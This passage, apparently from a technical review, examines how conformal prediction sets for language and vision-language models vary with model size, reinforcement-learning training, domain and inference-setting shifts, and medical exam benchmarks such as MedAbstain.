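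Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 only from 70.8% to 72.9% and reduced its average set from 2.41 options to 2.36, but the 34-billion version had much smaller sets. In the MobileVLM family, accuracy rose with model size but set size stayed about the same. Kostumov and colleagues published only the average of the two scores, so it is hard to tell how many of the exceptions come from APS.

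*The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, by Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), reports the scores separately. They tested 18 vision-language models on six datasets, from school science to university exams and medical images, again with a 90% target. They concluded that larger models are better at expressing uncertainty, writing that "models that know more also know better what they don't know".

The third score, the margin score, is supposed to use the gap between the two most probable options. As printed, the formula gives every option on a question the same value, so a set could only contain all the options or none. Some published margin sets average 1.0 option with 92% coverage, so the code must have computed something else, perhaps the gap between the top option and each candidate.

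Four families came in several sizes: Gemma 3, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.5. (Molmo did too, but its smaller version is a mixture of experts, which makes the sizes hard to compare.) Setting each model against the next size up on each dataset gives 36 comparisons per score:

| Score | Larger model has smaller sets | Same size | Larger model has larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 33 | 0 | 3 |
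| Margin | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| APS | 19 | 3 | 14 |

In two of the three LAC exceptions, the larger model was also slightly less accurate, so its larger sets are expected. The third exception is Gemma 3 on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams. The 12B model was three points more accurate than the 4B model, but its sets averaged 5.1 options, compared with 4.7. Its coverage was also 1.5 points higher, which explains part of the difference in set size.

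Under APS, the conclusion that larger models are more certain is much weaker. Qwen2.5-VL shows this best, because its two versions differ so much in size. Each cell gives the result for 3 billion parameters, then for 72 billion:

| Dataset | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university exams) | 40.6% to 52.9% | 3.1 to 3.0 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 94.1% to 95.8% |
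| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 18.7% to 25.6% | 8.6 to 7.9 | 8.5 to 8.0 | 90.7% to 93.1% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 65.0% to 79.0% | 1.9 to 1.6 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 97.0% to 98.9% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 65.9% to 73.7% | 2.0 to 1.8 | 3.4 to 4.2 | 97.8% to 98.7% |
| MathVision | 27.4% to 37.9% | 4.3 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 3.9 | 87.9% to 88.9% |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical images) | 40.6% to 63.8% | 4.1 to 3.8 | 4.1 to 4.8 | 92.7% to 96.3% |
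| Average | 43.0% to 55.5% | 4.0 to 3.6 | 4.4 to 4.6 | 93.4% to 95.3% |

The larger model was more accurate and had smaller LAC sets on all six datasets, but its APS sets were larger than the smaller model's on four of them. Its APS sets were smaller only on MMMU-Pro and MathVision, where even the larger model was usually wrong. This fits the earlier explanation for large APS sets, which depends on the model giving right answers with near-certainty.

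The pattern is similar across all 16 models with token probabilities. The correlation between average accuracy and average set size is about −0.96 under LAC and −0.75 under APS. Small differences in these results mean little, though. Azad and colleagues give no error bars, and MMMU has only 794 questions, so coverage on it could easily change by a percentage point or two with a different random split.

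### Do larger models know what they don't know?

Small prediction sets are not evidence that a model's confidence is well calibrated. Azad and colleagues don't report ECE or AUROC. They report entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option, and treat low entropy as a sign of good calibration.

Their own results show why this is a mistake. On MathVision, Gemma 3 27B had an average entropy of 0.137. For the average to be that low, the model must have given its top answer an average probability of at least 0.90, but it was right on only 33.3% of the questions, so its ECE must have been at least 0.57. Its low entropy reflected severe overconfidence. Its LAC sets averaged 4.4 options, which is a much better indication of how unreliable its answers were.

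Kostumov and colleagues measured ECE and found little relation between it and set size. Qwen-VL-Chat had the largest sets of their ten main models and the lowest average ECE, at 3.5%.

*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* used a different kind of test, and its results support a cautious version of the claim about size. Newer and larger models handled anomalous and inherently ambiguous images better than earlier models did. But the models still tended to follow instructions too strictly, which often led them to invent an answer.

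### Newer text models

In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu tested six text models of 1 to 13 billion parameters in August 2025, using MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and two medical datasets. They sampled 20 answers per question and used each answer's frequency in place of its probability.

They report that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets. However, they show set sizes only in a chart and give no accuracy table, so the strength of this relationship is hard to check. On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.51 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.82 for one with 8 billion, and from 0.70 to 0.73 between the two sizes of Vicuna. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.64 at 3 billion parameters and 0.63 at 7 billion. The increase for Llama may not be due to size alone, because only the larger model was instruction-tuned.

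A more direct follow-up to the text benchmark appeared in October 2026. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same five datasets, with six options per question, to develop a score that changes less when someone rewords the question. Their baselines include LAC and APS for three sizes of Qwen3, a family from 2025:

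| Model | Reading comprehension, LAC | Reading comprehension, APS | Commonsense inference, LAC | Commonsense inference, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.56 | 5.57 | 1.66 | 5.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.71 | 6.00 | 1.28 | 5.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.49 | 5.74 | 1.30 | 5.69 |

The largest model's LAC sets are smaller than the smallest model's on both tasks, but the middle-sized model doesn't fit this trend on reading comprehension. Xin and colleagues don't give the two larger models' accuracy alongside these results, so we can't tell whether a more accurate model had larger sets in any of these comparisons.

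The APS sets are useless here because they contain nearly all six options, with coverage of 99% or more. For Qwen3-14B on reading comprehension, every set contained every option. In the 2024 benchmark, the older Qwen-14B's APS sets averaged about 2.5 and 3.0 options on the same two tasks. The newer models probably give their top answers probabilities even closer to 1.

LAC can fail in a similar way. On the dialogue task, Qwen3-8B's LAC sets averaged 5.72 options with 99.0% coverage. Xin and colleagues also tried a score based on the negative logarithm of the probability LAC uses. This score ranks the options in the same order as LAC, so the two should give the same sets, apart from ties. But with the logarithmic score, the sets averaged 3.38 options with 90.9% coverage.

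Rounding is the likely cause. If a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.000000001 and 0.00000000001, subtracting each from 1 can produce the same rounded number, while their logarithms remain clearly different. If many right answers are tied like this, the prediction sets include nearly every option, and a larger and more confident model can look very uncertain under LAC only because its scores were rounded.

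Xin and colleagues' own method shows that set size also depends on which part of the model the answer is read from. They trained a small network to predict the right option from the language model's internal state. On summarisation, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 94.4% and reduced the average set from 2.52 options to 1.00. They trained the network on thousands of labelled questions, so it may partly have learned to recognise how the false summaries were written. Even so, the letter probabilities evidently left out much of the useful information inside the model.

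### Models that hide their probabilities

None of these tests provides much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the developers of those models usually withhold token probabilities. Azad and colleagues could get token probabilities for only two commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, they instead asked the model to write a likelihood for each option. They checked this method on GPT-4o mini, whose real probabilities they had. The correlation between the written and real probabilities averaged only 0.29 over five datasets, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04. The published results also seem to contain an error, because Claude's accuracy, coverage and set sizes are the same on all six datasets, and so are GPT-4o mini's. These figures therefore can't show whether stronger closed models are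 more certain.

Repeated sampling is a better substitute for the raw scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models, up to early 2026. They expected methods without access to the raw scores to do worse, but found that they tended to produce smaller prediction sets and coverage closer to the target, especially for open-ended answers. The comparison covers different methods on different tasks, so it doesn't prove that hiding the scores is harmless.

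Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, would need sampling even if their probabilities were public. Suppose a model concludes B in seven of ten attempts and C in the other three, and each time assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter it has just reached. The probability from any one attempt makes the model look almost certain, but the split across the ten shows considerable doubt. Measuring that doubt takes a lot of computation, because 20 attempts at each of the 2024 benchmark's 50,000 questions would mean a million reasoned answers per model.

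*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies conformal prediction to large reasoning models, but its sets contain whole reasoning traces with their answers. On CLEVR-Math, a set of visual arithmetic problems, sets for the model LMM-R1 averaged 2.76 traces at an error rate of 0.4, compared with 5.00 for an earlier method. Neither average is comparable with the number of answer options in a set at an error rate of 0.1.

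No published test seems to have compared the option sets of current reasoning models of different sizes at equal coverage. For models that are right more than 90% of the time, such a test would also need harder questions or a higher coverage target.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied more closely how the training behind reasoning models affects their confidence. This training, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, uses problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

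Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Training improved accuracy, but overconfidence also rose from 0.312 to 0.362, as measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

The reward explains much of this. Suppose a model answers B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and B is right. Its average reward is 0.6, and it can raise this to 1 by always answering B. The reward doesn't favour keeping any probability on C, however uncertain the model was. Ma and colleagues prove that, without a term that encourages varied answers, a model can get the highest reward by putting all its probability on one correct solution. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that a reward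 for correctness alone encourages guessing, because a wrong guess is penalised no more than an admission of ignorance.

One could add a reward for calibrated confidence, but Ma and colleagues show that it can work against the reward for accuracy. Let $R$ be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, $\phi$ the confidence attached to that solution, $c$ the model's average confidence on the problem, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. The two directions of improvement then have the inner product

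$$\langle\nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

If the model is overconfident, more confidence increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If correct solutions tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive too, and the product is negative. A step that makes correct solutions more likely then also raises confidence that is already too high. For an underconfident model, the sign would flip, and progress on one aim would help the other.

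To remedy this, they have the model state its confidence after the solution, and train the solution and the stated confidence with separate rewards. The reward for the confidence depends partly on how many of the model's solutions to the same problem were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and accuracy was about as high as under ordinary GRPO.

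Other groups have found different remedies for the same problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, so training can adjust it directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches the model to state a wider range of confidence levels and only then starts reinforcement learning, which improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. Overconfidence therefore seems to result from what developers reward, rather than being an unavoidable effect of reasoning or size.

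The effect of this training on prediction sets is less clear. If it raised all confidence scores without changing their order, LAC sets would stay the same, apart from rounding. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the variance of confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. If right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart as their confidence converges, a model could become more accurate and still need larger sets than its new accuracy would suggest. Testing this would require measuring the same model's prediction sets before and after reinforcement learning.

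## Does the guarantee survive a change of questions or settings?

A calibrated threshold may no longer fit if users start asking different questions, an operator changes the model's settings, or further training changes the model's confidence. The proof of 90% coverage then no longer applies, and actual coverage can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### How a change breaks the rank argument

In the first example, with 19 calibration questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold was 0.83. The prediction set misses the right answer only if that answer's score is among the two highest of the 20 scores (the 19 calibration scores and its own). The chance of this is 10% if every rank is equally likely.

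Suppose the new questions are harder, and the scores of their right answers range evenly from 0.4 to 1. Then 28% of these scores are above 0.83, so coverage drops to 72%. A threshold of 0.94 would restore it to 90%, but we can't find that threshold from the old questions alone. The higher threshold would also make the sets larger.

With easier questions, coverage rises above the target. If no right answer scored above 0.5, coverage would be 100% and the sets would be larger than necessary.

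Coverage can fall even if every question is of a familiar kind. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested a single cut-off and found that coverage was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. A user who later asked mostly about landmarks would therefore get less coverage than promised.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

Kumar and colleagues saw coverage fall to about 83% when they calibrated on one exam subject and tested on another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to prevent such losses by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Their method needs labelled questions from the old subject and a batch of questions from the new subject, which don't need labels:

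1. A small language model turns every question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A classifier learns to tell old questions from new ones by their embeddings. For each calibration question, it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the question belongs to the new batch.
3. Each calibration question gets the weight $w_i=\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$, where the second fraction corrects for the sizes of the two groups.
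4. The threshold is the smallest calibration score $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q}w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+\lambda}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The number $\lambda$ corresponds to the "+1" in the ordinary formula and by default equals the largest calibration weight. If all the weights are 1, the result is the ordinary threshold.

Suppose the ten lowest-scoring of the 19 calibration questions look unlike the new questions and get a weight of 0.5, while the other nine get 1.5. With $\lambda=1.5$, the denominator is 5 + 13.5 + 1.5 = 20, so the scores up to the threshold need a total weight of 18. The total is 17 at a score of 0.83 and 18.5 at 0.94. The threshold therefore rises to 0.94, as the harder new questions required. The weighting works here only because the calibration questions that resembled the new ones were also the harder ones.

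An older version of weighted conformal prediction uses the new question's weight in place of $\lambda$. For text, that weight can be so large that every set contains every option. Lin and colleagues avoid this with a $\lambda$ that depends only on the calibration questions, so the whole batch also shares one threshold.

Uneven weights still have a price, because they make the calibration data count for less. The *effective sample size* is

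$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 15 for the 19 questions above. Lin and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ makes up at least $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ of the denominator. It follows that with $\alpha=0.1$ and an effective sample size below nine, the threshold is infinite, just as it is with fewer than nine ordinary calibration questions.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than the usual one. It assumes that questions with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both subjects, and that this distribution changes only gradually as embeddings move apart. If the scores are also independent of each other given the embeddings, then

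$$P(\text{right answer in the set})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-2L\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\bigl[\pi_i\,d(Z_i,Z_{n+1})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a calibration question's share of the denominator, $d$ is the distance between its embedding and that of the new question, and $L$ limits how fast the scores can change with distance. Nobody knows $L$ in practice, so the formula shows what the loss depends on but not its size. Reweighting also can't detect a change in the answers alone, such as a higher death rate among patients whose records look the same.

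To test the method, Lin and colleagues reused the option probabilities that Ye and colleagues had published for 16 models on MMLU. They divided the questions into 17 subjects and, for each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, calibrated on one and tested on the other, using LAC and a 90% target. With the ordinary threshold, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls rarer, while the sets grew modestly. The results appear only in charts, so the exact gain is hard to determine.

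Coverage improved most where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the change of subject and doesn't merely enlarge all the sets. But simply raising the threshold can produce the same pattern. In the example above, raising it from 0.83 to 0.94 adds 18 percentage points of coverage on the hard questions and only five on the familiar ones. Setting $\alpha=0.05$ would give the same threshold without any weights. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter target would show how much the weights contribute.

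### Refusing unfamiliar questions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, take a different approach: they test whether each new question fits the calibration data and refuse to answer if it doesn't. Their test compares the model's entropy on the new question, $u_{n+1}$, with its entropy on the $n$ calibration questions:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration questions with }u_i\ge u_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

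If only three of 99 calibration questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, $p$ is 0.04. SConU refuses the question if $p$ is at or below a chosen level $\delta$. By the usual rank argument, it refuses at most a fraction $\delta$ of questions that are exchangeable with the calibration data.

Without the test, miss rates could be far above the allowed rate. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options, with a threshold calibrated on psychology and an allowed miss rate of 0.28. The miss rate on mathematics was 0.83. After SConU removed the unfamiliar questions, it was 0.15. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and an allowed rate of 0.20, calibrating on biology led to a miss rate of 0.56 on chemistry. Filtering brought the miss rate within the limit for all pairs of subjects.

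Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions SConU refused, so these gains are hard to judge. They set $\delta$ equal to the allowed miss rate, so in the psychology experiment the test could refuse up to 28% of questions even if the subject hadn't changed. It presumably refused far more on mathematics.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set would have contained the right answer. This can only lower $p$, so SConU-Pro refuses at least as many questions, and the limit of $\delta$ on needless refusals is no longer guaranteed. With thresholds from psychology or biology, the remaining sets had one answer on average, and most miss rates were zero. The filter seems to have kept mainly questions that were easy for the model.

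Entropy also can't identify questions on which the model is confidently wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, its entropy is low and the question passes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining several measures of uncertainty.

Another option is to find a nonconformity score that is less sensitive to the subject. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, a different group of Wang and colleagues measure how much seeing the question raises the probability of the model's answer at each layer, and combine this with how often the answer appears among the samples. Across MMLU-Pro subjects, their score gave an average miss rate of 0.119, compared with 0.144 for SConU-Pro, and reduced the average set size from 2.17 answers to 1.80. They say that a better score doesn't restore the formal guarantee after a change of subject.

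### Changing how the model runs

Coverage can fall even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two settings that operators often change: *quantisation*, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and the temperature applied to the token probabilities.

Earlier experiments found that temperature hardly affected average LAC set size, but they recalibrated the threshold each time. Suppose instead that the threshold stays at 0.83, which admits any answer with a probability of at least 0.17. If the probabilities of four answers, A to D, are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains A and B. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.002, so the set contains only A. If B is right, the set now misses it, although the model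 and its ranking of the answers haven't changed.

The audit covered eight models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with three levels of precision and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The table shows average coverage over the eight models when they ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%, and the score was LAC:

| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
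|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The effect is probably worst on MMLU-Pro because the models often get its questions wrong. A low temperature reduces the probability of most answers that the model doesn't rank first, including many of the right ones.

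Set size alone is misleading here because it makes the models look much more certain. On MMLU-Pro, the average set shrank from 7.1 options with matching settings to 4.0 with different ones, but these smaller sets missed the right answer more than a third of the time.

The effect also varied between models. On DBPedia-14, calibrating with different settings lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average coverage to 79.5% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 94.6%. But when the audit averaged over all four running temperatures at 4-bit precision, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage was only 22% with the worst choice of calibration settings, and more than three quarters of its sets were empty. A likely reason is that at a low temperature this accurate model gives nearly all right answers a probability close to 1, which sets the threshold too high for even its top answer to reach at a higher temperature.

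Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the quantisation is enough to cause losses. Their averages support this better for temperature than for quantisation. When they held the running temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the levels of precision, the calibration settings still included all four temperatures, so most of the mismatches involved temperature as well.

APS also lost coverage when the settings differed. On CommonsenseQA, its average coverage fell from about 98% to 89%. The lower figure looks acceptable only because APS exceeded the target when the settings matched.

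Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend three changes to how researchers report coverage. Researchers should state whether they assume fixed settings, a stable mixture of settings or unknown settings. They should report how coverage changes with the settings that may vary in use. If those settings are unknown in advance, researchers should include a method designed for that case.

### What each remedy costs

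Recalibrating is the most reliable remedy. After a change of settings it needs no new labels, because the old questions are still representative and the model only has to answer them again (2,500 to 8,000 questions per dataset in the audit). If the model is new, long answers need new labels because they contain different claims. This was the situation when Chen and colleagues used a threshold from GPT-4's claims to filter other models' answers.

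New questions need new labels too. With 100 of them, actual coverage typically falls within about three percentage points of 90%, and with 1,000 within about one. The other remedies save labels but cost something else:

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | What it guarantees after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating | Labelled cases that match the new use | Labelling or computation | The full target, on average |
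| Reweighting | Unlabelled new questions | Somewhat larger sets | The target minus an unknown loss |
| Refusing unfamiliar questions | Only the old calibration data | Unanswered questions | Nothing for questions that pass the test |
| Using the strictest threshold | Calibration under every possible setting | Larger sets | The target for each setting tried |

The audit shows the cost of a stricter threshold most clearly. These are averages over the eight models on MMLU-Pro, again at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5:

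| Threshold | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| From the settings in use | 90% | 7.1 |
| From all twelve settings pooled | 69% | 4.4 |
| The highest of the twelve | 92% | 7.5 |
| Two-stage method | 97% | 8.6 |

Pooling guarantees coverage only on average over the mixture of settings. At 4-bit precision, coverage was about 90% over all four temperatures combined, but 69% at the lowest temperature.

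In this table, the highest threshold seems to enlarge the sets only slightly, because the lowest temperature needs a high threshold anyway. Over all four temperatures, however, it raised the average set size on CommonsenseQA from 2.0 to 3.8 of five options. The two-stage method first estimates which settings are in use and then takes the highest threshold among the plausible ones. Its sets are even larger because it splits the allowed error rate equally between the two stages.

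When the questions change, there is no list of possible settings from which to take the highest threshold. The user can lower $\alpha$, but how far depends on how much harder the new questions are. Labelling a small sample of the new questions can at least reveal a failure. At 90% coverage, a sample of 200 would have about 20 misses, give or take four, so 40 misses would be strong evidence that the old threshold no longer works.

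## How do prediction sets perform on medical exam questions?

Medical exam questions are multiple-choice with one official answer, so conformal prediction works on them the same way it does on general benchmarks. Researchers have used these questions to check whether models that are more accurate on medical exams are also more certain.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models for *Knowing When to Abstain*, which introduced a benchmark called MedAbstain. It combines 1,007 questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank for medical training. The MedQA questions have five options, and the AMBOSS questions have about 5.7 on average. The study calibrated on 30% of the questions with $\alpha=0.1$ and used both LAC and plain APS. These are the results for 16 of the models on the unmodified questions,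 without solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size | AMBOSS accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 1.94 | 4.55 | 76.4% | 2.41 | 5.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 2.32 | 3.36 | 56.9% | 3.25 | 3.89 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 2.06 | 2.90 | 55.0% | 3.31 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 2.54 | 4.32 | 66.6% | 3.01 | 4.94 |
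| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 2.89 | 3.18 | 53.9% | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 2.66 | 3.44 | 50.0% | 3.85 | 4.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | 3.06 | 3.62 | 49.6% | 3.73 | 4.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 3.26 | 3.56 | 45.4% | 3.85 | 4.41 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.0% | 3.80 | 4.24 | 45.3% | 3.86 | 5.02 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.6% | 3.39 | 3.53 | 42.7% | 4.51 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 2.80 | 3.39 | 43.3% | 3.99 | 4.15 |
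| GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 3.51 | 3.96 | 45.4% | 4.07 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% | 2.93 | 3.42 | 36.7% | 4.17 | 4.37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 4.15 | 3.99 | 33.1% | 4.92 | 5.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 4.03 | 4.29 | 28.7% | 4.84 | 4.99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.6% | 4.38 | 4.84 | 19.3% | 5.14 | 5.56 |

Random sets would need an average of 4.5 options on MedQA and 5.1 on AMBOSS to reach 90% coverage. GPT-4.1's LAC sets are much smaller, but its APS sets are about as large as random ones. Machcha and colleagues don't report coverage, but the APS sets may have exceeded the coverage target, as they did for confident models in the 2024 benchmark.

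Machcha and colleagues conclude that set size falls as accuracy rises, more clearly under LAC than under APS. Across 21 models on MedQA, the correlation between accuracy and set size is −0.93 for LAC but only −0.44 for APS. The four GPT models account for most of this difference; without them, the APS correlation is −0.90.

### Larger models on the two exams

The same tables allow a check on size. Setting each open model against the next size up in its family gives 23 comparisons over the two exams. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini are presumably smaller than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which adds four more:

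| Models | Score | Larger model has smaller sets | Larger model has larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | LAC | 21 | 2 |
| Open | APS | 20 | 3 |
| GPT | LAC | 4 | 0 |
| GPT | APS | 0 | 4 |

(The count leaves out Qwen3-32B, because some of its runs appear to have failed. They show an accuracy of about 17% and exactly one option in every set.)

One of the two LAC exceptions is Qwen3-14B on AMBOSS, which was also less accurate than Qwen3-8B. The other is on MedQA, where Qwen3-8B was almost ten points more accurate than Qwen3-4B but had larger sets, averaging 3.06 options against 2.80. When the prompt includes four solved examples, Qwen3-8B has the smaller sets, averaging 2.85 options against 3.13. With only about 300 calibration questions per exam, coverage can easily miss the target by two or three points, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 options mean little.

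Under APS, both GPT models had larger prediction sets than their small versions on both exams, despite being far more accurate. Plain APS produces this pattern when a model gives its right answers probabilities close to 1. A hospital that chose between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano by smaller APS set size would pick nano, the less accurate model.

### An option to abstain, and a missing fact

Machcha and colleagues also changed the questions in two ways, by adding an option to abstain and by removing a key fact. For the second change, GPT-4.1 mini listed the facts in each question, picked the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrote the question without it. For example, a question about a torn aorta might lose the detail that the pain radiates to the back.

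The median changes in LAC set size on MedQA, across the 21 models, were as follows:

| Change to the question | Median change in set size |
|---|---|
| Abstention option added | +0.62 |
| Key fact removed | +0.34 |
| Both | +1.08 |

Machcha and colleagues infer that an abstention option raises uncertainty far more than missing information does. But adding the option also lengthens the answer list, which can enlarge the prediction sets even if the model is no less certain about the medical answers. The same is true of "I don't know" in the 2024 benchmark. Removing a fact doesn't lengthen the list, so the resulting increase of 0.34 is better evidence of added uncertainty.

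The median also doesn't show how strong and weak models differed. For the four most accurate models on MedQA, the missing fact enlarged the sets more than the abstention option did. GPT-4.1's average set grew by 0.71 options when a fact was missing and by 0.11 when the model could abstain. Removing a fact may affect these models more because they have more of the medical knowledge needed to use it.

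Larger prediction sets did not reliably lead models to abstain. The Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, abstained on 9%, 10%, 19%, 38% and 13% of complete MedQA questions, so model size made no consistent difference. Some models abstained only slightly more often when a fact was missing. Phi-4's rate rose from 1.3% to 3.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.7% to 3.6%. Solved examples, some with "abstain" as the right answer, helped certain models on incomplete questions, raising Qwen3-8B's rate from 13% to 29%, but they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%.

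The published abstention rate is exactly zero for all four GPT models in every setting. This may be a recording error, because GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on MedQA fell from 54% to 41% when the questions included an option to abstain, which is odd if the model never chose it.

In a small check of the Qwen models, human annotators judged 49 questions with a missing fact. They thought a clinician should defer or ask for more information on 38 of them. The model abstained on only five of those 38, and on two others where the annotators saw no need to defer or ask.

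In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models still rarely abstained, even when given only the options without the question.

### The GPT-4.1 exceptions

Machcha and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 as an exception to the rule that larger sets go with lower accuracy. They write that the abstention option raised both its accuracy and its LAC set size on both exams, when the prompt contained solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their tables don't bear this out:

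| Exam | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.5% to 84.7% | 4.56 to 4.47 | 2.37 to 3.61 |
| AMBOSS | 81.9% to 81.6% | 5.02 to 5.04 | 3.17 to 4.33 |

Accuracy and set size rose together only on MedQA under APS. The LAC sets on MedQA shrank slightly, although the abstention option generally makes sets larger.

The step-by-step results for GPT models look unreliable, so these exceptions are weak evidence about how accuracy relates to certainty. With the step-by-step instruction and no solved examples, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on MedQA dropped from 54% to 25%, and every LAC set contained all five options. This may be because the models started writing out their reasoning where the test expected an answer letter.

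### Coverage by medical specialty

Testoni and Calixto (2025) asked in *Mind the Gap* whether the findings of Ye and colleagues extend to clinical questions. Their conformal test covers three 70-billion-parameter models: the general-purpose Llama-3.1, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and OpenBioLLM, which had further training on biomedical text. The test set has 145 four-option questions from each of six specialties.

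Each model answered every question 20 times, with the options reshuffled each time, and an option's nonconformity score was one minus its frequency. Testoni and Calixto set one threshold per model. To enter the set, an option had to appear in at least seven of the 20 answers for Llama, five for DeepSeek and four for OpenBioLLM. Each cell gives coverage, then average set size:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
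|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.5%, 1.08 | 93.8%, 1.18 | 90.1%, 1.40 |
| Cardiology | 83.4%, 1.06 | 94.5%, 1.21 | 92.4%, 1.43 |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4%, 1.11 | 91.0%, 1.14 | 89.0%, 1.38 |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3%, 1.08 | 92.4%, 1.16 | 86.2%, 1.40 |
| Neurology | 85.4%, 1.10 | 95.2%, 1.21 | 91.0%, 1.43 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.7%, 1.10 | 93.1%, 1.16 | 89.7%, 1.32 |
| Paediatrics | 87.6%, 1.04 | 96.6%, 1.21 | 92.4%, 1.42 |
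| Definitions | 80.0%, 1.00 | 93.3%, 1.13 | 86.7%, 1.27 |
| Diagnosis | 85.2%, 1.09 | 95.3%, 1.19 | 89.7%, 1.44 |
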